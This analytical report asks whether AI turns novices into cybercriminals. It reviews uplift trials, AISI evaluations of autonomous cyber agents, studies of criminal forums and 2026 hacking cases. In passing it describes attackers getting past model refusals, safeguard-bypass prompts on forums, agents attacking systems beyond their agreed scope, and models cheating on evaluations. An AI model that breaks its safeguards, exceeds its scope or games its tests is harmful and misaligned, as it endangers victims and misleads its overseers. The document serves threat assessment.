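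The estimates for completing the chains were generally not statistically significant, partly because the harder chains were too hard. If almost nobody in either group finishes, completion rates can't show a benefit, however much AI helped along the way.

Another reason is the small number of people in each tier. RAND's summary gives single estimates without confidence intervals, but an invented example shows how wide such intervals can be. Suppose 15 of 39 novices with AI and 8 of 39 without it completed the easiest chain. The difference is 18 points, as in the trial, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +38, so AI might have made no difference or almost tripled the success rate. The researchers would have needed roughly 100 novices in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an 18-point effect.

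Whether novices gain more than technical people is less certain still, because it depends on the difference between two uncertain numbers. If the technical groups were the same size and about half their members completed the chain, the 13-point gap between the tiers would have a margin of error of about 30 points. The speed figures also include only people who finished. If AI enabled some weaker novices to finish slowly, the true gain in speed would be larger than 2.2.

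Safeguards also held people back. Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups, which slowed them down. But the main limit was probably that a novice still had to understand the AI's advice, carry it out and notice when something had gone wrong.

### When AI does the work

RAND later gave the same challenges to an AI agent. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running code, with the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Human participants had eight hours and almost never solved the harder ones. The researchers included no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their instructions to the agent and intervened only when a process hung.

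Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could do the same. That is plausible, but no novices took part, so the follow-up tested the agent and was not an uplift trial. A researcher may recognise a hung process more quickly than Leon would. The researchers also noticed one model using progress a different model had already made on a target, which saved it time and money. They see this as a warning that agents could exploit systems whose owners have not fully cleaned up after an earlier attack. It also means that at least one of the quick results may be partly due to another model's earlier work.

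Between the studies, the models improved and the AI took over the work. RAND tested only two of the four possible combinations of these two factors.

| | A person carries out the attack with a chatbot's help | An agent carries out the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Models of 2025 | Almost nobody completed the harder chains | Not tested |
| Models of April 2026 | Not tested | Completed every challenge |

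*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* helps to separate the two changes, because AISI ran every model as an agent. It compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a simulated attack with 32 steps, and the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 to 9.8. An agent running on an early model would therefore have been of little use to a beginner, so better models must explain much of RAND's result.

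AI's change of role from helper to operator matters more, though, for who can attack. A beginner's own understanding limits what he can do with AI as a helper, so he may get stuck even with excellent advice. When AI is the operator, the limit is mostly the agent's ability, and a beginner and an experienced programmer who set the same goal may get much the same result. Nobody has yet published a test comparing novices given an agent, novices given a chatbot using the same model, and novices given neither.

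### Who gains most

Three other studies cover people of different skill levels. *Script Kiddie Uplift* (Che, Poveda and colleagues) tested novices on eight tasks like those a low-skill attacker might try. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied penetration testers, who break into systems with the owners' permission to find weaknesses. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a contest run by Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training, using the company's own figures.

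| | Che and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Hack The Box contest (company data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38 novices | 40 testers, nearly all experienced | 1,078 teams, from weak to elite |
| What AI did | Wrote code for the person to use | Ran the attack while the person directed it | Worked as an agent for 120 teams |
| Comparison | Internet only | A matched tester without AI, chosen by lot | 958 teams without AI agents |
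| Main result | 0.88 more steps completed per attempt | 13 of 20 reached the internal network, against 3 of 20 | Up to 1.4 times as many tasks completed |

The study by Che and colleagues is the closest to Leon's situation, and it found a modest gain of 0.88 of a step (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71), so AI helped at least a little by this measure. A second analysis, which combined the results task by task, found no significant difference. It estimated a 59% chance that a person with AI would outperform a person without it, where 50% would mean no difference (interval 46% to 72%). Both analyses cover mid-2025 models used as helpers.

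Che and colleagues also found that weaker performers gained most. Among people who did tasks both with and without AI, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of that gain may not be due to AI. If the ranking used people's results without AI, someone who just had a bad first attempt would count as a weak performer and would probably improve on the next task anyway.

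*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, by Schachner and Wachter (2026), offers only weak support for the idea that AI helps beginners get started. It follows a single student who used an AI agent framework for almost a year and found that it gave her an overview and a structure. She was a co-author and had already spent about six years working with computer systems.

The contest results seem to suggest the opposite, but they are hard to interpret because teams chose whether to use AI and Hack The Box grouped them by how well they did. It reported that elite teams with AI produced up to 4.1 times as much as those without, while lower-performing teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams, often because the agent was stuck in an unproductive loop. If AI lifted a team of beginners into the middle of the rankings, that team would no longer count as low-performing, and the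 AI teams left in the low group would be those it had failed to help.

The solve rates also fit poorly with the headline that AI hinders rookies. Across all active teams, those with AI had 3.2 times the solve rate of those without, but among the top 5% the ratio was only 1.7. Mitchell also reports that AI sometimes helped weaker teams solve more challenges. The contest is therefore evidence that inexperienced people waste time with agents, but poor evidence that agents don't help them. Hack The Box may well be right that employers should train people to supervise AI, but the company would benefit if they did.

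The trial by Yu and colleagues shows more clearly what experience adds. They paired 40 testers by experience and randomly chose one person in each pair to have access to Claude Code running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model. Everyone had eight hours to attack the same simulated company network. The tester with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, and testers with AI found 15.3 weaknesses on average, compared with 5.6 for those without. However, the highest individual score went to someone without AI.

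The researchers also ran the same agent once with no one directing it. It found 22 weaknesses, more than the average for either group, but never got from the outer part of the network to the internal part. It kept working on one application that led nowhere. One participant whose AI had stalled on the same application sent it to a different one, and it got in. Another participant's AI reported that it had run out of options, but the participant told it to look further and reached the internal network. A third accepted a similar report and stopped.

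Leon would have little basis for overruling an AI that told him to give up. But the trial can't show how he would have done, because it included no true beginners. Only one pair was in the lowest of four experience tiers, and both of its members had done practical penetration-testing projects. An agent could also take him further into crime than he meant to go. Of the 20 testers with AI, 15 attacked or scanned systems outside the agreed limits at least once, compared with two of those without it.

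Together, the studies suggest that beginners gain most on short tasks they could not have started alone. Experienced people gain most on long, open-ended attacks, where someone has to notice that the agent is stuck and decide what to try next. Their advantage lasts only while agents need that help. The agent that Yu and colleagues used was far from the strongest available, and newer ones have completed whole attacks without direction.

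### How long a task AI can complete alone

Researchers measure an agent's independence by its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete alone with a chosen reliability. They measure a task's length by how long a human expert would need to do it. For example, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

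In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, a two-hour horizon would grow to nearly six hours at the first rate and nearly 12 at the second. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends.

Other groups have found similar rates. Lyptus Research tested models on 291 cyber tasks and estimated that the horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to figures published by The Decoder. Using results from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, AISI calculates that the horizon for software engineering has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024.

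These estimates depend on how much computing researchers allow, which they usually limit in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI had capped each task at 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time. Its *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the cap to 50 million increased the best models' horizon from roughly two hours to 14 and made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper. Lyptus Research found that the horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the limit was ten million tokens instead of two million. Anyone can buy more computing, so a beginner with money could get a more capable AI attacker without learning anything.

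The 14-hour figure is shaky because in May 2026 the longest task in AISI's set took an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Experts had timed just over a third of all the tasks, and the other times were estimates. METR (2026) has the same problem, with measured human times for only five of its 31 longest software tasks. The overall trend is much more certain than any single time horizon.

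The best models now complete nearly all of AISI's separate tasks, so longer simulated attacks give a better idea of what they can do. AISI runs these on practice networks called cyber ranges. It estimated that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, the range with the 32-step attack. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, and a later version succeeded in six of ten attempts. This range and a second early one had no defenders, and the attacker started with access to the network.

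The newest result, from December 2026, is on a harder range called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the range has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route. Both models solved it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to reassess their resilience.

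Leon would have to work about three and a half hours to earn $50, compared with 17 hours to pay for a month of LabHost. But he could not buy what AISI tested, because the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. According to Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), which contains the consultancy's own data, every American developer of leading models that it tested now restricts autonomous attacks through refusals, screening or special authorisation.

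Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weaken that protection because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the model. In July 2026 AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. One of them, GLM-5.2, performed much like Opus 4.6, which RAND had used in its follow-up, so by July people could download a model with roughly the ability that had solved RAND's challenges.

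The level has risen since then. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that an open-weight model whose weights were released in November matched a closed model from June on three new ranges. Neither completed AISI's hardest range. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, a model that anyone can download could match GPT-6.2 Astra by about the middle of 2027. How many people would use it for crime depends on much more than its capabilities.

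### Questions to ask of an uplift claim

The questions below apply to any claim that AI has made beginners into hackers.

| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Were the people beginners? | "Less experienced" can mean a professional with a few projects behind them, and a test of an agent may involve no users at all. |
| What did the comparison group have? | A beginner who could already rent an attack gains less from AI than one who had only a search engine. |
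| Who decided which people got AI? | If people chose for themselves, keener or more skilled people may have chosen it. |
| Did AI help or operate? | A result for a chatbot may greatly understate what an agent can do for the same person. |
| Which model was it, and how much computing did it have? | A few months, or a larger budget, can turn failure into success. |
| What counted as success? | Finishing one more step is far from completing an attack, and completing an attack is still far from making money. |
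| How wide is the confidence interval? | "No significant uplift" may mean that the study was too small or the tasks too hard. |
| Could the target defend itself? | Most tests use systems with known weaknesses and no one watching for intruders. |
| Were the safeguards on? | With them off, a test shows what the model can do, which may be more than the public can get from it. |
| Did anyone check how the model succeeded? | AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, experts rejected a quarter of the weaknesses that testers with AI reported. |
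| Who published the figures? | A company that sells training or security has an interest in the answer, so its data need independent confirmation. |

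## Checking which offenders actually use AI

Experiments with volunteers can show what AI would help someone like Leon do, but not whether people like him use it to commit crimes. To find that out, an analyst has to look at what offenders write to one another on forums and what police and security researchers find after an attack.

A large collection of forum posts can show what is common among the people who post, while a single case can prove that something is possible, such as an amateur breaking into a company with AI. But cases in the news can't show how many such people there are, because journalists prefer cases that seem new. Suppose that 10,000 people hack something in a year and 200 of them rely mainly on AI. If journalists cover one in ten of the AI cases and one in a thousand of the others, readers will see 20 stories about AI and about ten about everyone else, so about two-thirds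 of the stories will concern 2% of the hackers.

### Reading the forums

Hughes and colleagues searched their collection of forum posts for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (describing a program to an AI model in plain language and using whatever code it writes). They kept only threads that began in or after November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. That left 97,895 threads, the last from 10 December 2025. A program grouped these by topic, and two people read and coded 3,203 of them by hand.

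The researchers chose the 3,203 threads in three ways. They drew 300 at random from different forums and years, and another 300 from across the topics. An AI model then picked out 2,603 that it judged to be about coding or hacking with AI. The researchers found the AI's selection wholly misleading when taken alone, although it looked the most useful because its threads were longer and more detailed. It left out several uses of AI that appeared in the other samples and were much more common. The model had also labelled 106 threads as accounts of AI helping someone past an obstacle. When the researchers read the threads, they found almost all of its detailed labels were wrong. An analyst who trusted the labels might have reported 106 cases of uplift, most of them false.

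Hughes and colleagues compared what they read with two scenarios. In the more extreme one, which they call the "stand-alone complex" after the science-fiction series *Ghost in the Shell*, AI agents let one person run an operation that now needs developers, hosts and support staff. In the milder one, "vibercrime", people at every level use AI for coding and routine jobs, but the business of cybercrime stays much as it was. Skilled people work somewhat faster, while newcomers produce fragile tools that they don't understand. The difference matters for estimating the number of offenders, because the stand-alone complex would mainly mean more crime from each offender, while vibercrime could mean many more offenders who each do little harm.

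They found traces of both scenarios, but concluded that even "vibercrime" might overstate what had changed by the end of 2025.

### Chatbots sold to criminals

Much of the early alarm about AI and crime concerned chatbots made for criminals, the best known being WormGPT. Sellers claimed to have removed the safeguards, and often to have trained the model on criminal material. Hughes and colleagues found that such products were advertised on most of the major forums until late 2024. Most replies came from people who wanted free access, speculated about the future of hacking, or enjoyed getting a chatbot to talk about forbidden subjects. People who wanted working code complained that they could not get it without expert help. The researchers found no significant evidence that any beginner had learned to hack or built a working tool this way.

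In 2024, people who appeared to be the developers of one discontinued product admitted that it was nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT. It ran on GPT-J 6B, a model anyone could download, and they said a well-known trick would get the same answers from ChatGPT itself. They also complained that the press had made their product sound worse than it was.

Hughes and colleagues think many people wanted these chatbots to feel that they belonged among hackers, just as beginners buy trivial criminal services or install software that hackers are known to use. If so, an advert for a criminal chatbot is evidence that people want to be hackers, but a poor guide to how many succeed. Security companies had a reason to make the chatbots sound important, because they were selling protection against them.

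### Who gained from ordinary AI tools

People who could already program got more out of mainstream tools such as ChatGPT than beginners did. They used the tools for ordinary programming, often in lawful jobs or hobbies, where AI saved them from searching the web to understand error messages. Beginners found ready-made attack scripts more useful. One forum member explained that someone who doesn't understand the basics can't tell which part of the code has broken, and will struggle even to ask the AI to fix it. When another member posted a method for disguising malware with AI's help, a reader mocked it, joking that malware like this would let threat analysts work an hour a day.

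The mockery could bias the study slightly, because beginners who expect it may keep quiet about using AI. Beginners who are doing well may also keep quiet. But the researchers also read beginners' questions, and if AI had been teaching large numbers of people to hack, they would probably have seen more people asking how to get the same results.

The clearest gains were in spam and petty fraud, which already depended on producing things in bulk. People used AI to fill websites that earn money from adverts and to write e-books on fashionable subjects. Romance scammers, who pretend to be in love with their victims, used it for messages, pictures and cloned voices. Most of these schemes still took a lot of tedious work and typically earned little, often a few hundred dollars a week. One member estimated that if 5,000 people copied a scheme to earn money from an invented online model, 4,995 would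 fail. Some romance scammers said they were losing victims to chatbots because lonely people could talk to an AI instead.

AI agents were almost absent from the forums. Hughes and colleagues found no market for AI that would set up servers, run booters, manage networks of infected computers or handle cashing out. These dull jobs limit the growth of criminal businesses, so the stand-alone complex depends on automating them.

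Safeguards did seem to help. From late 2024, members complained that prompts for getting round them were harder to find and usually stopped working within a week. Some turned to open-weight models on their own computers, where nobody could update the model to block their prompts, but found these models slower and less capable. Hughes and colleagues concluded that safeguards add enough effort and expense to make large-scale misuse hard to sustain, even though a determined person can get past them. This may no longer hold, because open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones.

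An AI company could also measure its safeguards from outside, as the researchers suggest, by tracking what people charge for fake images. In 2023 someone on a forum was selling fake nude pictures of women for a dollar each. Customers would not pay for something they could easily make themselves, so safeguards are probably still an obstacle if the price holds steady, and may be failing if it drops.

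### Silence on the forums

When a criminal tool works, other members usually start to sell it, write guides to it and charge for help with it, as happened with earlier tools. Hughes and colleagues found very little of this for AI, which is partly why they inferred that it was not yet giving anyone a large advantage.

The argument is strong for people who use open forums, but others may behave differently. The data exclude invitation-only groups and offenders who have moved to Telegram or Discord. Sellers may also use AI without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes a person in Britain who sold ransomware kits on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200, and who seemed unable to write working malware without Anthropic's model, Claude. A researcher reading the adverts would not have learned this. So AI could already have been helping some unskilled people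 become suppliers without any forum member discussing it.

Unlike forum researchers, AI companies can see the requests their users type. The same report described one user who had stolen data from at least 17 organisations with the help of Claude Code and had sometimes demanded more than $500,000. These demands don't show how much he earned. A company can also judge its users' skill only from what they type, and it can't see people who use other tools, such as an open-weight model run at home.

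Hughes and colleagues are wary of threat reports from AI and security companies, because the companies rarely publish the underlying data and have an incentive to present small experiments as a major development. They cite Anthropic's account of spies who used its model mostly to coordinate freely available tools, and a rebuttal that pointed to a high failure rate. The warning is reasonable, but AI companies have a less clear incentive to exaggerate than security companies do, since a report of misuse also shows that their own safeguards failed. Threat reports are better used like police cases, as evidence that a kind of misuse exists.

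### The cases of 2026

The forum data end before most of the best-known cases. The table covers six cases that became public between June and November 2026. In those that reached the police, the suspects had not been tried when the cases were reported.

| Case | Suspect | Earlier skill | What AI did | Victims | Money known to have been gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June, 14 companies | A young man in Ethiopia | Apparently little | Agents did nearly all of the hacking | At least 14 companies | None; an attempted theft of $4 million failed |
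| July, Bandai | A 15-year-old student in Japan | Self-taught programmer | ChatGPT helped to build the attack software | One company, which lost 46,812 user accounts | None |
| October, websites | An unidentified Chinese speaker | Unknown | Agents attacked websites | More than 100 companies | Unknown |
| October, Korean banks | An unidentified hacker, probably a Chinese speaker | Unknown | An automated tool looked for ways in | At least three banks | Unknown |
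| October, Seoul | A 32-year-old man and six others | Three years of mock hacking for a security firm | Agents broke into 60 organisations | More than 90 organisations | 300,000 won (about $230) |
| November, 19 targets | Chinese-speaking attackers | Unknown | An open-source tool ran the attacks | 10 of at least 19 organisations | Unknown |

Only three of the six cases have an identified suspect, and two of those three could already program or hack. The third, the man in Ethiopia, is the best evidence that AI can enable someone with little skill to hack.

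### The amateur who attacked 14 companies

*Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (Kashif, 2026) describes an investigation by OALABS, a security research group, that began when the owner of a hijacked server asked for help. The attacker had left his complete history of instructions on the server, so the researchers could see exactly what he had contributed. Most of his instructions were vague, such as "recon this", and full of spelling mistakes. *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (Help Net Security, 2026) adds that the agent found the weaknesses, wrote and ran the code to exploit them, and took the data. The attacker used Claude Opus, which is less capable than Anthropic's best model, and got past its refusals with little trouble.

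This is much stronger evidence than a suspect's own account, because the researchers could read the exact instructions he gave. A forum member may exaggerate his skill and a defendant may play it down, but this man did not know anyone would read his files.

He was not a complete novice, however. He had stored several AI agent installations stolen from other people, and the researchers thought that hijacking them was his usual way of working. The owners would then have paid for the AI, and any ban would have applied to their accounts. Leon would have to learn to do this or have an agent do it for him. Nobody knows how the man took over his first server, so he may have had some help or experience.

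His carelessness is also the reason we know about him. He had asked the same agent to edit his CV, which contained his full name and location, and the files placed him in Addis Ababa, according to TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*. An experienced attacker would be less likely to leave such a trail, so investigators may identify beginners more often than experts. That would make AI-assisted hackers as a group look less skilled than they are.

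The CV is also weak evidence of hardship, because someone rewriting a CV is probably looking for work but may already have a job. Nobody has reported whether he was unemployed or why he started hacking. He tried and failed to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency, so money was clearly part of his motive.

### Two Japanese cases

IBTimes UK's *How a 15-Year-Old Used ChatGPT to Wipe 46,812 Accounts* (2026) reports that police in Japan detained a 15-year-old, accused of obstruction of business, over an attack on the anime company Bandai Namco Filmworks. They suspect that he built the software with ChatGPT's help. He said he had no grudge against the company. He had taught himself to program, so he fits the older pattern of a technically curious teenager better than that of a beginner who was able to offend because of AI. Without ChatGPT he might have taken longer, or used someone else's script.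 The damage was considerable, but this is one of the cases that can be explained without lost income or easier tools.

An earlier Japanese case is much closer to Leon's situation. In May 2024 Tokyo police arrested an unemployed 25-year-old man on suspicion of making ransomware with instructions he had obtained from AI chatbots. He had no background in IT and reportedly wanted easy money. A court later gave him a suspended sentence. His motive fits the hardship explanation and his ability to make the program fits the easier-tools explanation, but police found no victims and he had earned nothing from the malware.

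### Three attackers nobody has identified

*How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, says that a security researcher watched for about two weeks in October as a Chinese-speaking hacker broke into websites belonging to more than 100 companies. The hacker's AI agents had tried more than 1,200 sites, mainly online shops, since 25 September, according to EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026). Reuters could not determine whether the hacker had stolen any data.

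Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) reports the researchers' estimate that the total cost was about $5,000. The headline of IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) gives $50, which is the AI bill for each attack. The two figures agree if the $50 covers only successful attacks, since 100 successes at $50 come to $5,000. About one attempt in 12 succeeded, so the cost spread over all 1,200 sites was about $4 each.

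An attacker who doesn't care which shop he breaks into can therefore make up for a low success rate with many attempts. That may suit beginners, who would have trouble breaking into one well-defended company. But $5,000 is about 350 hours' pay at Leon's warehouse, so someone who has just lost his income couldn't afford a campaign of this size unless he stole access to the AI, as the man in Ethiopia did.

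The hacker's skill is unknown. An agent may have done everything, or an expert may have set up the campaign carefully and left it to run. The skill of the attackers in November is also unknown. Zorz (2026), in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*, reports that Chinese-speaking attackers gained access or data at 10 of at least 19 organisations. Chinese-speaking operators ran both campaigns with the same open-source framework, so an analyst should check whether the same people were behind both before counting them as separate offenders.

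The bank attacks in South Korea took place between late September and early October. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike, an American security company, attributed them to an unidentified hacker who used a free penetration-testing tool together with AI models. *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026) reports that Shinhan Bank counted about 25,000 affected customers, while KB Kookmin Bank counted 119 and Hana Bank 89. The reported number of victims may depend more on what the attacker happened to find than on the attacker's skill.

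News reports often give the number of AI agents as if it measured the threat. For example, The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covers one of three campaigns analysed by the security company TrendAI. One person can start 44 agents as easily as one, so an analyst can't tell from the number who the operator was or whether he could have done the work without the agents.

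### A closer look at the Seoul case

The ring in Seoul is the most useful case because police have described the suspect's history, victims and income. On 26 October 2026 they announced that they had caught seven people suspected of stealing 8.2 million pieces of personal and company data over 13 months. The victims included hospitals, universities, private schools, golf courses and funeral companies.

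Korean headlines presented the case as proof that anyone can now be a hacker. 서울신문's *AI만 있으면 나도 해커” 대기업도 털렸다…“돈 안주면 개인정보 유출” 협박* (2026) begins with the Korean for "with AI, I'm a hacker too". 유 (2026), in *‘누구나 해킹’ 현실화… 비전공자가 AI로 개인정보 820만건 탈취*, calls the suspect a *bijeongongja*, someone who didn't study the subject at university. That is true of him, but a reader could easily take the word to mean that he had no background in computers, when in fact he did.

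박 (2026), in *'모두의 AI 해킹' 시대 왔나…개인정보 820만건 탈취 일당 덜미*, reports that from 2019 he worked for three years at a security company, carrying out mock hacking attacks, which is the work of a penetration tester. 何 (2026), in *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資*, reports that he had a degree in arts and sports and told investigators he had learned to hack from YouTube videos and blogs. The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026) reports instead that he learned at the security company. He may have done both, and either way he had more experience than nearly all the beginners in the uplift trials. The headline of Antipov (2026), *8,2 млн записей, 90 организаций, 1 бывший пентестер*, is much closer to the truth, because it calls him a former penetration tester.

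He had also been hacking before he started using AI seriously. According to 박, he first ran software that looks for weaknesses in websites. At the end of August 2026 he started using a coding agent with the same free penetration-testing tool found in the bank attacks. He then broke into 60 organisations in the 44 days from 31 August to 13 October.

With more than 90 victims in total, the group must have hacked at least 30 in the 12 months before that, or about 2.5 a month. With AI the rate was about 41 a month, about 16 times as high. This is a rare comparison of the same offender with and without agents, so it avoids the problem that people who choose AI may differ from those who don't. But he also became indiscriminate about his targets, so many of the later ones may have been easier to hack. He may also have worked longer hours, and police may have found better records of his most recent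 attacks.

AI therefore seems to have replaced labour much more than knowledge. Seoul police said an attack on this scale used to take a whole hacking organisation, which 何 also reports. The timing also suggests this, because the attacker was getting more done while police were arresting his accomplices, five of them between July and the end of September. However, nobody has reported what work the accomplices did.

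Breaking into 60 more organisations didn't make the group rich. It demanded 360 million won (about $272,000) from 38 organisations, or roughly $7,200 each. Only one paid, and it paid 300,000 won (about $230), less than LabHost used to charge for one month of fake bank pages. The group may have sold some of the data, but police have not announced any income from sales. Like most LockBit affiliates, it couldn't get victims to pay.

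The way police caught him also had little to do with AI, although they used it themselves to analyse evidence. One victim complained in June, two months before the ringleader started to use agents heavily. Police traced the accomplices first, then a man in his twenties who had given instructions over Telegram, and then found the ringleader in the hacking records. Only 15 of the victims had reported an attack, so if that one had not complained, the police might have started much later.

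### Questions to ask about an AI-assisted offender

Seoul police said that AI is lowering the barrier to entry into cybercrime. That may be true, but their suspect isn't evidence for it, because he had entered cybercrime years earlier. The table shows how a few questions would have revealed this.

| Question | Why it matters | Answer in the Seoul case |
|---|---|---|
| What could the suspect do before? | "No IT background" may mean only that the person has no IT degree. | He had done mock hacking professionally for three years. |
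| What did AI replace? | If it replaced knowledge, new people can offend. If it replaced labour, the same people can offend more. | Mostly labour, since the group had already hacked about 30 organisations. |
| How much did the suspect earn? | Stolen records and ransom demands are often huge when the income is tiny. | One victim paid about $230. |
| Who is speaking? | Police want victims to come forward, security companies sell protection, and reporters need a new angle. | Police, announcing the first arrest of this kind in the country. |
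| Who got caught, and how? | People who leave their name in a file are easier to identify than careful ones. | A complaint led police to his accomplices, and through them to him. |

A suspect's prior skill is usually the hardest thing to establish, because the suspect may be the only person who knows it. Employment records, old forum accounts and the first instructions someone typed to an agent are all better evidence than a press release. If none of these is available, the right entry is "unknown", as it is for three of the six cases. Entering "beginner" because AI was involved assumes the conclusion.

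### Have the cases overtaken the forum study?

The 2026 cases do not show that Hughes and colleagues misread their data. They studied what members of open forums were doing up to December 2025, and acknowledged that something might change in 2026. None of the main cases was public by then, and the Seoul suspect started using agents only in August 2026. The difference between 2025 and 2026 tools also fits the RAND experiments, in which novices using 2025 chatbots could rarely finish an attack, while an agent running on 2026 models could do so alone.

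Another possibility is that some people were already using agents well in 2025 but did not post about it. The Anthropic report is evidence that at least one person was. The unidentified attackers in the October and November cases speak Chinese and use free tools that anyone can download, so they don't need to buy anything on an English-language forum. If the most capable users were never on the forums, a forum study would miss them in any year. But this alone can't explain why the Seoul suspect, who was already offending, sped up so suddenly when he changed his tools.

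The finding that agents played almost no part in cybercrime is therefore out of date. The Seoul ring fits the forum finding that AI most helps people who already have skills. The man in Ethiopia doesn't, because his agent supplied the skill as well as the work, and the study would have led an analyst not to expect such a case. He is one person, known about only because he was careless, so his case shows that such offenders exist but not that there are many of them.

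The tool used in Seoul shows how uncertain the numbers still are. The same software was used against the banks, and Microsoft announced on 21 October that hackers linked to China had used it against hundreds of organisations, as 박 reports. It is free, and Leon could in principle download it. Yet none of its criminal users is known to be a beginner, and the only one whose history is public is a former professional.

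The findings about money have held up best. Hughes and colleagues argued that most cybercrime was no longer limited by technical skill but by the difficulty of organising the business and getting paid. In Seoul, a 16-fold increase in break-ins brought almost no income, and the man in Ethiopia got into 14 companies but failed in his one reported attempt at a large theft. The forum study deserves little weight in predicting the number of break-ins in 2027, but it is still a better guide than the headlines to how many people will make a living from them.

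## Estimating who will attack: a worked misuse threat model

Forum posts and criminal cases show that AI helps some offenders, but an analyst can't tell from them how many attacks to plan for. To estimate that, the analyst needs a misuse threat model, which is an explicit account of who might misuse a technology, how, how often and with what harm. The first version will be mostly guesswork, but it is still useful because people who disagree about the total can find out which part of the estimate they disagree about.

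### Five numbers for each group

The analyst first chooses one crime, one country and one year. Break-ins for money and booter attacks need separate estimates because they attract different people. The analyst then splits everyone who might commit the crime into groups by what they could do without the new tool. Each person should be in only one group, or the same attacks will be counted twice.

For each group, the analyst estimates five numbers and multiplies them:

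$$\text{loss per year} = N \times s \times a \times q \times L$$

*N* is the number of people in the group and *s* is the share of them who commit the crime that year. *a* is the number of attempts each offender makes, *q* is the share of attempts that succeed, and *L* is the average loss from a success. The total is the sum over all the groups.

Becker's condition affects *s*. Leon is part of *N* as soon as he would like the money, but he becomes part of *s* only if the crime looks worth his time, he finds a way to do it and he goes ahead. The table shows where each pressure on cybercrime enters the calculation.

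| Number | Hardship | Rented services | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the group (*N*) | More people need money, and jobless developers may join the skilled group | Some unskilled people become service buyers | Little direct effect |
| Share who offend (*s*) | Rises as lawful work pays less | Rises, since an attack takes less time and skill | Rises for the same reason |
| Attempts (*a*) | May rise with free time | Rise, since each attack needs less preparation | Rise most for people who already know what to attack |
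| Success rate (*q*) | No clear effect | Rises for the part that the seller handles | Rises most for people without skill |
| Loss per success (*L*) | No clear effect | Can rise if buyers get ransomware | Uncertain |

Hardship and AI mostly change different numbers. Because the numbers multiply, the effect of one depends on the level of the other.

### Before and after AI agents

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose a country has 1,000 skilled offenders who break into organisations for money and 20,000 people who buy services to do the same. Another million people, including Leon, would like the money but have no skill. Each successful attack costs the victim the same amount, so we only need to count successful attacks.

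In the model, 0.1% of unskilled people attempt an attack before AI agents are available. They make two attempts each, with a 1% success rate. With agents, 1% of unskilled people try, making five attempts each with a 10% success rate. Agents also triple the number of attacks that a skilled offender can make.

| Group | Before agents | Successes | With agents | Successes | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
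| Skilled offenders | 1,000 × 20 × 30% | 6,000 | 1,000 × 60 × 30% | 18,000 | 12,000 |
| Service buyers | 20,000 × 5 × 5% | 5,000 | No change | 5,000 | 0 |
| Motivated people without skill | 1,000,000 × 0.1% × 2 × 1% | 20 | 1,000,000 × 1% × 5 × 10% | 5,000 | 4,980 |
| Total | | 11,020 | | 28,000 | 16,980 |

The number of offenders rises from 22,000 to 31,000, and all 9,000 new offenders are beginners. But the 1,000 people who were already the most skilled account for 71% of the extra successes. A police force that looked only at first-time arrests would conclude that beginners had caused the rise in successes.

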